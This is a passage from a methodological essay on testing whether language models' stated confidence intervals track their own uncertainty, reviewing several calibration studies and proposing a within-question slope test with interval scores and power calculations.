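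| The model has information about its uncertainty that its bounds don't use | flat or rising | something else, such as disagreement between repeated answers, predicts errors better than width does |
| The model has no such information | flat or rising | neither its answers nor its internal state predicts which answers are wrong |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same model. For the two models that Bahaj and colleagues tested, pooling questions of very different sizes would have kept the correlation near zero whatever the models did. That is enough to explain the low correlation, but the flat hit rates still need an explanation.

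### Understanding the percentage and acting on it

Bahaj and colleagues designed their test to work without introspection, so failing it is weak evidence that a model can't introspect. The simpler conclusion is that the model didn't follow the instruction.

LifeEval, the test with ages at death, offers some evidence on whether models understand the percentage. The reasoning models' confidence mostly followed the margin, which would be hard without some grasp of what a probability is. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with the margin, so it plausibly doesn't understand the percentage. Without a similar result for GPT-4o-mini, we can't say which explanation fits its flat hit rates.

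*LLMs are Overconfident* suggests that models have trouble distinguishing rare events from even rarer ones. A 99% interval is allowed one miss in 100 questions and a 99.8% interval one in 500, but a model might treat both as "almost never". This could explain why coverage is flat near the top of the scale, but it can't explain why GPT-4o-mini's hit rates are flat between 60% and 95%, where the allowed misses fall from 40 in 100 to 5 in 100.

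### Underestimating the tails

As the requested level rose, the newer models in QuantSightBench widened their intervals, but their coverage fell further short of that level. Intervals that are too narrow by a constant factor wouldn't normally produce this pattern. If errors are normally distributed and every interval is 70% as wide as it should be, coverage is 63% at the 80% level, 75% at the 90% level and 83% at the 95% level, so the shortfall shrinks from 17 points to 12.

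A growing shortfall suggests that the models underestimate extreme outcomes in particular. They might use only part of their own distribution, as in the perception tunnel hypothesis, or they might widen their intervals to match a normal curve when extreme outcomes are more common than that curve implies. However, the shortfall would also grow if a model's intervals responded only partly to the percentage, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models underestimate extreme outcomes.

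### Wider intervals where errors are larger

Qin and Andriushchenko also checked whether models give wider intervals when their forecasts are less accurate. They divided each interval's width by the true value and compared the result with the relative error, using the interval's midpoint as the model's estimate. All the models gave relatively wider intervals where their errors were larger, but the strength of the relationship varied considerably.

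A model needs some information about which forecasts will go wrong to systematically give them wider intervals, so the result suggests that the models are sensitive to difficulty. It doesn't depend on whether they understand the percentage, because the requested level was always 90%.

But dividing both quantities by the true value can create such a relationship where none exists. Suppose a model answers "80 to 120" to each of five questions whose true values range from 25 to 400.

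| True value | Width divided by true value | Error divided by true value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.90, even though the model gave the same interval every time, because a small true value makes both ratios large. Dividing the width by the model's own estimate avoids this, since the result is 0.4 for all five questions.

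Using the midpoint can also inflate the relationship. Suppose a model gives a median of 100 and an interval from 10 to 1,000, and the true value is 100. The median is exactly right, but the midpoint is 505, so this wide interval counts as a very inaccurate forecast. The prompt also asked for a median, so Qin and Andriushchenko could have used that instead.

Both problems matter most when forecasts are wrong by large factors or intervals are very lopsided. If most estimates were within 20% of the truth, dividing by the true value would make little difference. The relationship is probably at least partly real, but the published analysis doesn't show how strong it would be with a better measure.

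Another result from the same benchmark doesn't require dividing by the true value. Coverage was about 86% on questions where the models finished after one round of searching and 65% where they took five. Qin and Andriushchenko interpret the extra searching as a sign of a harder question. If they're right, the models searched more on harder questions but didn't widen their intervals enough to keep coverage constant.

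That would fit the idea that models have information that they don't fully use when setting their bounds. But the figures combine all the models, and the models that generally search more may be worse forecasters. A lack of relevant articles could also prolong the search and make the forecast worse, even if the model had no sense of its own uncertainty.

### Predicting the spread of answers from inside the model

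Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, looked for uncertainty inside models instead of asking models to state it. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *hidden states*, which it uses to calculate what to write next. They tested whether the hidden states can be used to predict, before a model writes any numerical answers, how much those answers will vary.

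The researchers mainly used Llama-2-7B, a small open model that writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave it a series of 3 to 40 numbers and had it predict the next one, collecting 100 answers for each series. Some series came from sine waves and other curves with varying amounts of noise, and others were purely random numbers.

They then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict the distribution of those 100 answers from the model's hidden states. The probe used the states from the last eight layers at the end of the input, 32,768 numbers in all. One part of it predicted the order of magnitude and another predicted the value within that order, so that series with large numbers wouldn't dominate the training.

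The probe had to predict seven quantiles, from the 2.5th percentile of the answers to the 97.5th. For a quantile level $\tau$, a predicted quantile $\hat q$ and one of the model's answers $y$, the training penalty was

$$\max\bigl(\tau(y-\hat q),\ (1-\tau)(\hat q-y)\bigr)$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, the penalty per unit of distance is 19 times as large for an answer above the predicted quantile as for one below it. The probe's average penalty is therefore lowest when 5% of the answers lie above $\hat q$.

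The researchers compared the predicted and actual distances between the 25th and 75th percentiles, each divided by the median, and found a strong correlation. They also checked how many of the model's answers fell inside the probe's 90% intervals.

| Series used to train the probe | Series used to test it | Answers inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| artificial | new artificial series of the same kinds | 90.5–91.3% |
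| real | other series from the same collections | 88.5% |
| real | series from collections not used in training | 82.1% |
| artificial | real | 67.7% |

The real series included US births and airline passenger numbers. The probe worked well on familiar kinds of data, but much less well when it was trained only on artificial series. On the artificial series, coverage was similar for Llama-3-8B and slightly lower for Phi-3.5-mini.

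The probe was also less accurate in the tails. For series between −1 and 1, its average error was 0.05 at the median and about 0.6 at the outermost percentiles. Some of the error in the tails is unavoidable, because only two or three of the 100 answers lie beyond the 2.5th percentile. The researchers also had the model discard its least likely options at each step, which trimmed the tails of those answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the extreme values that matter most for a 95% or 99% interval.

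All these figures describe the spread of the model's own answers, not their accuracy. If a model answers "42" a hundred times and the true value is 60, a probe that predicts no spread is perfectly accurate even though the model is wrong. The researchers compared the probe's single-number predictions with the actual next value and found them about as accurate as the model's, but they didn't check whether the model's errors were larger when the predicted spread was wider.

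The probe may also have learned to detect noise in the input series rather than the model's uncertainty. Noisy series probably lead to more varied answers, so detecting noise could be enough to predict the spread well. For single-number predictions, the researchers ruled out similarly simple explanations by comparing the probe with baselines such as the average of the series. They report no such comparison for the spread.

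Finally, the models never wrote intervals in this study, so we don't know whether their written bounds would have reflected the spread of their answers. The study is good evidence that small models' hidden states contain information about how much their answers will vary. It doesn't show that this information measures the models' ignorance, or that they can use it when they write an interval.

### Confidence before and after exploring alternatives

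Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether disagreement between repeated answers predicts errors better than stated confidence does. They gave 270 questions on facts and mathematics to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. For each question, they collected ten short answers, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how evenly the answers were spread across the groups.

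Disagreement among the model's answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, its answers disagreed less on the first 88% of the time. When the model stated its confidence immediately, its confidence was higher on the first only 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

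The researchers then made the model reason longer by adding "Wait," whenever it stopped too early. With about 200 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), the figure rose to 72%. With about 3,400, it reached 85%. On questions of fact, the confidence became more informative even though the answers hardly improved. With 200 tokens, the figure rose from 66% to 84%, while the share of correct answers rose only from 51% to 53%.

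At least for this model, the repeated answers contained information about likely errors that its immediate confidence didn't reflect. Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that the model has no hidden measure of confidence, so it must write out alternatives before it can estimate its confidence. To support this, they had GPT-4o-mini read only DeepSeek's reasoning and estimate the probability of each possible final answer. The uncertainty in those estimates identified wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (84% against 85%).

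These results show that immediate confidence was poor, but they don't rule out a hidden measure that the model could base it on. The prompt told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and in the printed example it wrote "My confidence is high". An outside reader could pick up such remarks, whatever their source. The two scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on which questions were uncertain. The 66% for immediate confidence on questions of fact is low, but better than chance.

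More reasoning doesn't reliably improve interval coverage. In QuantSightBench, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1's coverage rose from 77% to 78% at medium effort and then fell to 76% at high.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found a weak link between models' stated confidence and their internal probabilities in a larger comparison, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They studied 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, they asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135.

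When the researchers instead compared average ratings with average probabilities across combinations of model, task and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. Most of this correlation arose because models trained to follow instructions had higher values on both measures than models without that training. The correlation was only 0.26 among models without the training and practically zero among models with it. Pooling the two types made the relationship look stronger here, whereas pooling in the interval experiment would have hidden a relationship.

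Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a "lossy channel", meaning that the written number leaves out some of the internal information, for instance when ratings cluster near the top of the scale. In their analysis, the correlation was higher when ratings were more spread out, but the gaps between the ratings and the internal probabilities were also larger.

Criticism, approval and even irrelevant text in the prompt all increased the models' reported confidence and weakened its link with their internal probabilities. Telling the models to base their ratings on those probabilities made no significant difference. They may have understood the instruction but been unable to follow it, or they may equally have misunderstood it. The internal probabilities are also an imperfect standard, because they can be badly calibrated.

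The multiple-choice study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contains a more direct example of unused information. For one group of wrong answers, the models' confidence was near zero when the prompt presented the answer as the user's, but rose to as much as 60% when it presented the same answer as the model's own. The models could evidently recognise these answers as wrong but didn't use that knowledge when rating them as their own.

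This evidence makes it unlikely that models generally lack information about their uncertainty. It is less clear whether they use it when they write numerical bounds, because most of these experiments didn't test that. The most relevant evidence on intervals is that merging GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers captured many true values that a single interval missed.

### Does a high correlation show awareness?

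If a correlation near zero can't show that a model lacks awareness of its confidence, would a high one show that the model has this awareness? Three hypothetical models forecast Pittsburgh's high temperature for tomorrow and for a day next month, where the correct standard deviations are 3 and 10 degrees.

One model has no information about its own uncertainty, so it assumes a standard deviation of 6 degrees for every question and applies the normal multipliers. Another uses both correct standard deviations but always gives a 90% interval, whatever level is requested. The last uses both the requested level and the correct standard deviation. The table gives their interval widths in degrees and the pooled correlation between level and width across the usual five levels.

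| Model | Tomorrow, 60% | Tomorrow, 95% | Next month, 60% | Next month, 95% | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no knowledge of its uncertainty | 10.1 | 23.5 | 10.1 | 23.5 | 0.98 |
| Knows its uncertainty, ignores the level | 9.9 | 9.9 | 32.9 | 32.9 | 0 |
| Does both | 5.0 | 11.8 | 16.8 | 39.2 | 0.46 |

The fixed rule, which uses no information about uncertainty, gets the highest correlation, and the perfect model gets less than half of that. Comparing widths only within the same question would fix part of the problem, because the perfect model would then also score 0.98, but the correlation still wouldn't distinguish it from the fixed rule. A high correlation shows only that the interval widths depend on the requested confidence level.

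We couldn't reliably detect the fixed rule from average coverage either. At the 60% level, its intervals would contain the true temperature 91% of the time for tomorrow but 39% of the time for next month. Averaged across the two questions, coverage would be about 65% at the 60% level and about 88% at the 95% level, which looks like fairly good calibration. To detect the problem, we have to compare the model's interval widths with its errors.

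Even widths that follow errors perfectly wouldn't prove self-awareness. Anyone who knows about weather would give a wider interval for next month than for tomorrow, and a model could do the same from general knowledge, without using any information about its own state. Stronger evidence would be an interval that widens because this particular model lacks information that other models have.

### The case for reading it as a lack of awareness

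Bahaj and colleagues' preferred interpretation still has some merit. A model that is aware of its uncertainty, understands percentages and follows instructions should widen its intervals. If it doesn't, at least one of those abilities is missing or unused, and flat widths should make us somewhat more inclined to think it is awareness.

How much a low correlation should raise the probability that a model is unaware of its uncertainty depends on how often aware models also give widths that barely vary. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of unaware models and 50% of aware models do so. Someone who began with even odds should then put the probability that the model is unaware at 64%. The human experiments suggest that the share of aware respondents who give such widths isn't small. Jørgensen's developers gave almost the same widths for 80% and 98% confidence, and few people would conclude that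 they had no idea how uncertain their estimates were.

*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) provides similar evidence from older models. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and a Mistral model answered reasoning questions and then had the chance to reconsider. Their second answers were often less accurate overall than their first, and the prompt's wording affected how readily they changed their answers. They also strongly tended to overstate their confidence. The researchers concluded that the models of the time had no "internally coherent sense of confidence". Still, the models were more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones, which suggests that they had some information about their accuracy, even if they used it inconsistently.

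*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an online research report, tested for such information without asking models to describe their confidence. In its "Delegate Game", a model tries to maximize its team's correct answers by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate, whose ability it can judge from earlier rounds. The researchers had already tested the model on every question, so they could check whether it kept the ones it knew.

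In most models, keeping a question correlated with knowing the answer more than chance would predict, but the highest correlation was only 0.32. Some of that correlation may come from visible clues, such as the length of the question. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* adjusts for several such clues and still finds evidence of self-knowledge, though other clues could explain part of it.

The game also shows that a model can have useful information and still perform badly. GPT-4o's choices were related to which questions it could answer correctly on all four sets, but on one set its threshold for answering was too low, so it answered too many questions itself and lost the benefit. A model that writes the same narrow interval at every confidence level could similarly have some information about which answers are doubtful but no reliable way to turn it into bounds that match a given percentage.

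## How should such a test be designed and read?

In the 2025 study's correlation, differences between questions outweighed any effect of the requested confidence level. A better test compares interval widths for the same question across confidence levels, and it needs less data. Bahaj and colleagues collected about 173,000 intervals for each combination of model and prompt (6,926 questions, five levels, five answers each). With 200 questions, the same scheme takes 5,000 intervals, which is enough for a fairly precise answer.

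### Choosing the questions

The test should use questions whose answers the model can estimate but doesn't know. If the model knows an answer, the right interval is a single point at every confidence level, so the question can't show whether interval width responds to the level. If a question asks about a company without naming it, the interval mostly reflects the model's guess about which company it is.

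Quantities that nobody knows yet are a good choice. For QuantSightBench, Qin and Andriushchenko kept only questions that depended on uncertain future outcomes and filtered out those that simple arithmetic or recall could answer. Such filters miss some questions, though. One of the paper's three printed examples is how much climate finance a year developed countries have agreed to provide by 2035. Governments settled on $300 billion in November 2024, so a model with a news archive could look it up.

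The researcher can catch these cases in a pilot by asking a model each question ten times for a best guess and dropping the questions that get the same guess every time. The pilot should use a different model from the one being tested, because otherwise the selection would depend on the tested model's knowledge and distort its coverage. The answer format should also allow decimals, since rounding to whole powers of ten can hide increases in interval width.

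### Asking for each level

The tester gives the model every question at every confidence level, changing only the number in the prompt. One possible wording is: "Give a lower and an upper bound so that the true value lies between them with 90% probability and is equally likely to fall below as above. Include all your uncertainty, not just sampling error." The phrase about falling below or above specifies a central interval without adding a second number. Bahaj and colleagues' prompt contained tail percentages and advice for when the model was unsure, as well as the confidence level, so any of the three could have changed the width or kept it from changing.

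The test should ask for each confidence level in a separate conversation, so that the model can't see its 60% interval when it writes the 95% one. A second arm should ask for all the levels at once, to check whether seeing them together affects the widths. In *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, Budescu and Du (2007) had people give several intervals for the same stocks, including 50% and 70% intervals, and found the judgements internally consistent, though usually slightly miscalibrated. Jørgensen's software developers each saw only one percentage and barely responded to it. The two studies differ in other ways, but a model might show the same contrast.

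Asking the same question several times at each confidence level shows how much the widths vary when the prompt stays the same. Five answers per level is a reasonable start. Setting the model to always choose its most probable next word would make the repeats nearly identical, but it wouldn't eliminate width changes unrelated to confidence, because changing "90" to "95" could still alter the model's reasoning.

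A placebo helps rule out the alternative explanation that larger numbers in a prompt lead to larger numbers in the answer. The researcher keeps the requested level at 80% and changes an irrelevant number, for example from "question 60 of 100" to "question 95 of 100". The interval widths should stay the same.

A small addition to the test helps explain a failure. The prompt can supply the distribution, for example by stating that the temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 70°F and a standard deviation of 10°F. The 60% interval should then be 61.6 to 78.4°F and the 95% interval 50.4 to 89.6°F. A model that gets these wrong has trouble turning a percentage into an interval.

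The other addition is to show the model its own intervals and ask how likely each is to contain the answer. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes experiments in which Teigen and Jørgensen did this with people. With a model, the test is more informative if it includes narrower and wider versions of each interval with the same center. If the model gave a central 80% interval and its uncertainty is normally distributed, it should assign about 48% to an interval half as wide and 99% to one twice as wide. The prompt shouldn't reveal whose intervals they are, because models report more confidence in answers presented as their own. The researcher also shouldn't assume that the model will be better calibrated when judging intervals than when producing them. Winman and colleagues found a large difference in people, but Budescu and Du found none once they measured miscalibration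 the same way in both formats.

### Rules for awkward answers

Some answers will have zero width, an infinite bound or no readable numbers, and the researcher should decide how to treat them before seeing any results. Dropping them one by one can bias the test. Suppose a model is asked for a number of vaccine doses and answers "3 to 3" at 60% confidence and "2 to 4" at 95%. Deleting the first interval because its width is zero, which has no logarithm, removes the clearest sign that the intervals widen as confidence rises.

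For whole numbers, a simple remedy is to add one to every width, since "3 to 3" covers everything that rounds to 3. The widths in the example become 1 and 3. For other quantities, the researcher can set a minimum width equal to the precision of the true value. The share of zero-width answers at each confidence level is also worth reporting. *LLMs are Overconfident* told models to give a single power of ten if they put at least the requested probability on it. A model that is 92% sure of one power should therefore give that power alone at the 90% level and a range at the 95% level.

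An infinite interval has an infinite score. To keep it in the analysis, the researcher can cap it at limits chosen in advance for each question, such as zero and the world's population. The researcher can retry once when an answer is unreadable, which includes answers whose lower bound is above the upper one. If failures remain, the researcher should estimate the slope only from questions with a usable answer at every confidence level, and should report the failures by level.

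Extreme but readable answers should normally stay in the analysis. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) advise against removing erroneous forecasts in a regular evaluation. They removed a few themselves, fewer than 0.2% for any model, because these had too much influence on the averages, but their purpose was to illustrate a method.

### The slope

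The main analysis fits one line to all the widths, but lets every question have its own starting point:

$$\log w_{ij} = a_i + b\,\log z_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the width for question $i$ at level $j$, and $z_j$ is the normal half-width for that level, from 0.84 at 60% to 1.96 at 95%. The *question effect* $a_i$ captures whatever makes one question's intervals wider than another's at all levels, including its units and how much the model knows. The noise $e_{ij}$ is the variation between repeated answers. The slope $b$ measures responsiveness. If the model's uncertainty is normal, $b$ is 1 when the widths respond fully to the confidence level and 0 when they don't respond at all.

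The perfect forecaster whose pooled correlation was only 0.27 gets a slope of exactly 1. Changing milligrams to grams lowers all of a question's log widths by the same amount, so it changes $a_i$ but not $b$. Experimental psychologists use the same reasoning when they test one person under several conditions. In *Using Confidence Intervals in Within-Subject Designs*, Loftus and Masson (1994) show how to compute confidence intervals for these experiments that exclude the differences between people.

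A slope of 1 is the target only for normal uncertainty. Fitting the same line to perfect intervals from other distributions, at the five levels from 60% to 95%, gives different targets:

| Shape of the model's uncertainty | 95% width divided by 60% width | Slope for a full response |
|---|---|---|
| All values within limits equally likely | 1.58 | 0.54 |
| Normal | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Normal on a log scale, one standard deviation = factor of 2, width in ordinary units | 2.94 | 1.27 |
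| Laplace (sharp peak, heavy tails) | 3.27 | 1.40 |

A slope of 0.5 could therefore come from a model with normally distributed uncertainty that adjusts its interval widths half as much as it should, or from one that adjusts them fully but whose uncertainty is uniform within some limits. The questions with a supplied distribution help distinguish these cases because the correct widths are known. A slope near 1 on those questions and 0.5 on the others would suggest that the model interprets the percentage correctly and that its own distribution has short tails.

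### When to measure width on a log scale

The third row of the table has a simple remedy, which is to measure the width itself on a log scale, as $\log U - \log L$ instead of $U - L$. The target is then 1 again. (The fitted line takes the logarithm of the width in either case. The choice here is about how to measure the distance between the bounds.)

A log scale suits positive quantities that a forecaster might get wrong by a factor. A blog post, *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), has a good example. Its author guessed that the American football player Tom Brady had thrown for between 20,000 and 100,000 yards in his career, then widened the range by half to allow for overconfidence. On a log scale the centre is about 45,000 and the new range is 13,000 to 150,000. Doing the same in yards would have given 0 to 120,000, with a lower bound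 that nobody could believe. (The true figure, 89,214, was inside the original range.)

Temperatures in Fahrenheit, calendar dates and changes that can be negative should stay on their ordinary scale. For counts that may be zero, Bosse and colleagues suggest adding a small constant $a$ before taking logs. The constant makes little difference to values more than five times as large as $a$, but a very small $a$ gives numbers near zero too much weight. The researcher should choose the scale and the constant for each question in advance, since either choice can change the slope.

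### How many questions

The precision of the slope depends on the noise, the number of questions and how far apart the levels are. Let $x_j$ be the distance of $\log z_j$ from its average over the levels:

| Requested level | $z_j$ | $\log z_j$ | $x_j$ | $x_j^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.842 | −0.172 | −0.429 | 0.184 |
| 70% | 1.036 | 0.036 | −0.221 | 0.049 |
| 80% | 1.282 | 0.248 | −0.008 | 0.000 |
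| 90% | 1.645 | 0.498 | 0.241 | 0.058 |
| 95% | 1.960 | 0.673 | 0.417 | 0.173 |

The squares add up to 0.464. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the model answers each of 200 questions once per level, the standard error of the slope is

$$\operatorname{SE}(b) = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.464}} \approx 0.05$$

A noise of 0.5 in log width means that a typical interval is wider or narrower than usual for that question and level by a factor of about 1.65. The 0.5 is an assumption to check in the pilot. The formula also assumes that the noise is independent across answers and the same size at all levels, and that every question has the same slope.

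The last assumption is the least plausible. If the true slopes vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error rises to about 0.06. Repeating each question five times then lowers it to 0.04, but spreading the same 5,000 answers over 1,000 different questions lowers it to 0.03. So once the researcher has a decent estimate of the noise, adding questions lowers the standard error more than repeating them does. Resampling whole questions, with all their answers, gives a standard error that allows for varying slopes.

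An average slope of 0.5 might also come from a model with a slope of 1 on half the questions and 0 on the rest. Checking this requires many answers to each question at each confidence level, because with one answer per level the slope for a single question has a standard error of 0.73.

Closely spaced confidence levels make the slope estimate less precise. With QuantSightBench's 80, 90 and 95%, the squares add up to only 0.091, so 200 questions give a standard error of 0.12. Replacing the 70% level in the table with a 30% one would cut the error from 0.05 to below 0.03, since a 30% interval should be less than half as wide as a 60% one. But the slope would then depend heavily on that one level, and a model may respond oddly to a request to be "30% sure". Plotting the average log width at each level shows whether one level largely determines the slope, or whether the intervals stop widening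 near the highest levels.

### Why a perfect correlation is not enough

The rank correlation between confidence level and interval width doesn't show whether the intervals widen enough. Suppose a model's 60% intervals are exactly right, but its slope is 0.4. Its 95% intervals are then $2.33^{0.4}$, or 1.40, times as wide as its 60% intervals. They reach 1.18 standard deviations either side of the best guess instead of 1.96, so they contain the answer about 76% of the time. Without noise, the rank correlation within every question is still 1, because each increase in level widens the interval, and it would be 1 even with a slope of 0.01.

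The slope also fails to detect one kind of problem, as a comparison of four models with normal errors shows. The last column gives the average interval score in standard deviations (lower is better).

| Model | Slope | Rank correlation | Coverage at 60% | Coverage at 95% | Average score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its correct 60% interval | 0 | undefined | 60% | 60% | 10.6 |
| Widens partly | 0.4 | 1 | 60% | 76% | 7.0 |
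| Widens fully, but every interval is half as wide as it should be | 1 | 1 | 33% | 67% | 8.9 |
| Gets everything right | 1 | 1 | 60% | 95% | 4.7 |

The third model adjusts its interval widths perfectly to the percentage, but its 95% intervals are worse than those of the model that widens its intervals only partly. A report of such a test should therefore give the slope, the coverage at each level and the score. With 200 questions, the standard error of coverage is 3.5 points at a true rate of 60% and 1.5 points at 95%, which is easily small enough to tell these four models apart.

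The test should also report *nesting*, meaning whether the 60% interval lies inside the 95% one, because width alone can't show this. Suppose a model predicts a temperature of "54 to 70" at 60% confidence and "66 to 90" at 95%. The second interval is wider, but the two contradict each other. The 60% interval implies a 20% chance that the temperature is below 54, while the 95% interval implies only a 2.5% chance that it is below 66.

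An interval trivially contains an identical one, so the report should count three outcomes separately: the 95% interval contains the 60% one and is wider, the two are the same, or the 95% interval doesn't contain the 60% one. Noise will produce some failures even in a good model. With a slope of 1 and noise of 0.5, a single 95% interval is wider than a single 60% interval only 88% of the time, and nesting fails even more often because the centres also move. A fair baseline is how often one 60% interval contains another 60% interval for the same question. In the arm that asks for all levels at once, the intervals should almost always nest.

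### The interval score

The interval score for a requested level $c$, bounds $L$ and $U$, and true value $y$ is

$$S_c = (U - L) + \frac{2}{1-c}\,d$$

where $d$ is the distance from $y$ to the nearest bound if the interval misses, and zero otherwise. Suppose a model's 90% interval for the temperature in Pittsburgh is 54 to 86°F and the actual high is 91. The width is 32, the miss is 5 degrees and the penalty is 20 per degree, so the score is 132. An interval of 50 to 90 would have scored 40 + 20, or 60. Had the high been 75, the narrower interval would have won by 32 to 40.

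The average penalty is lowest for the correct central interval. Raising the upper bound by one degree always adds one point to the penalty, but at the 90% level it also removes about 20 points whenever the temperature turns out higher than the bound. These effects balance when the chance of a higher temperature is one in 20, or 5%, which is the chance a central 90% interval should leave above its upper bound. *LLMs are Overconfident* contains a proof for the general case. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) use only central intervals in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* because other kinds are conceptually difficult to score, which is another reason to ask for central intervals in the prompt.

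The log version replaces $L$, $U$ and $y$ with their logarithms. For a 90% interval of 40 to 60 mg and a true value of 80 mg, it is

$$\log\frac{60}{40} + 20\,\log\frac{80}{60} = 0.41 + 5.75 = 6.16$$

An interval of 40,000 to 60,000 with a true value of 80,000 also scores 6.16. On the ordinary scale, the two scores would be 420 and 420,000.

Logarithms should be applied to the forecast and the outcome before scoring. Bosse and colleagues warn that taking the logarithm of a finished score can reward overconfidence, and that dividing a forecast by the value that later occurs can also reward dishonest answers. Suppose the true value is equally likely to be 50 or 200, so that guesses of 50 and 200 are equally reasonable. When error is divided by the true value, the average error is 0.38 for a guess of 50 and 1.5 for a guess of 200. On a log scale, both guesses have the same average error.

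A miss costs 5 per unit at 60% and 40 at 95%. To combine levels, Bracher and colleagues multiply each score by $(1-c)/2$, which makes every unit of a miss cost 1 at all levels. With the model's median $m$ and $K$ levels, the *weighted interval score* is

$$\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac{|y-m|}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1-c_k}{2}\,S_{c_k}\right)$$

They also split the total score into width and penalties, which shows why one forecaster beats another. In their example from the 2016/2017 flu season, two statistical models, SARIMA and KCDE, gave intervals of similar width. SARIMA's 80% intervals contained 88% of the observations, and KCDE's contained all of them. SARIMA's coverage was closer to 80%, but KCDE had the better average score (0.25 against 0.35, where lower is better) because its intervals were in better places, which coverage doesn't measure.

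### Does width follow error?

None of this shows whether the model gives wide intervals to the questions it is likely to get wrong. To test this, the researcher needs one width and one error per question. The width can be the average log width over all levels and repeats. The error is the distance between the true value and a median that the model gives in a separate conversation, measured on the same scale as the width and not divided by the true value. The researcher should compare temperature questions only with each other, and do the same for questions on a log scale.

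The correlation between log width and log error won't approach 1 even for a perfect forecaster, because luck makes some errors on hard questions small. If the correct widths typically vary by a factor of two and errors are normal, the best possible correlation is about 0.53. Sorting the questions into four groups by width makes the results easier to interpret. Coverage should be similar in all four groups, and if the widest group's intervals are four times as wide as the narrowest group's, its median error should be about four times as large.

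Testing a second model on the same questions provides a further check. If model A's widths predict A's errors no better than model B's widths do, A's widths may only reflect how hard the questions are in general. If each model's widths predict its own errors better than the other model's widths do, each model's intervals probably reflect something about its own knowledge.

### Which claims the results support

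| Result | What a researcher may claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Slope near 0 with a small standard error | the requested percentage doesn't control the width | whether the model can gauge its uncertainty |
| Slope near 0 in separate conversations, near the target when all levels appear together | the model can order and space the levels, but doesn't apply a single percentage on its own | whether it would do so with a different prompt |
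| Slope clearly above 0 but below the target, with coverage falling further short at high levels | the model widens its intervals too little | whether it responds weakly to the percentage or underestimates the tails |
| Slope at the target, coverage too low at every level | the model responds to the percentage correctly and is overprecise | why it underestimates its errors |
| Slope at the target, coverage right on average, width unrelated to error | the model applies a rule that happens to suit this set of questions | whether the rule would work on other questions |
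| Slope near 0, width rises with error | the model is sensitive to difficulty but ignores the percentage | whether it recognises its own ignorance or only hard questions |
| Slope and coverage on target, width rises in proportion to error | the intervals are reliable for questions like these, at the levels tested | whether they reflect self-knowledge |

A slope should be called "near 0" only if the data rule out a large slope, not merely if it fails to reach statistical significance. If the estimated slope is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.06, the researcher can rule out a true slope above about 0.14 at 95% confidence. That excludes intervals widening by more than about 13% between stated confidence levels of 60% and 95%. With 10 questions instead of 200, the same estimate would be compatible with a slope of 0.5, so it would be only weak evidence that the slope is near 0.

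Claiming "awareness" requires the most evidence. Even the last row of the table doesn't justify it unless the model's widths also predict its own errors better than another model's widths do. A flat slope alone doesn't justify "unaware" either. That claim would also require that the model's widths be unrelated to its errors, that its reported confidence stay the same when the researcher stretches an interval, and that its repeated answers disagree no more on questions it gets wrong than on questions it gets right.
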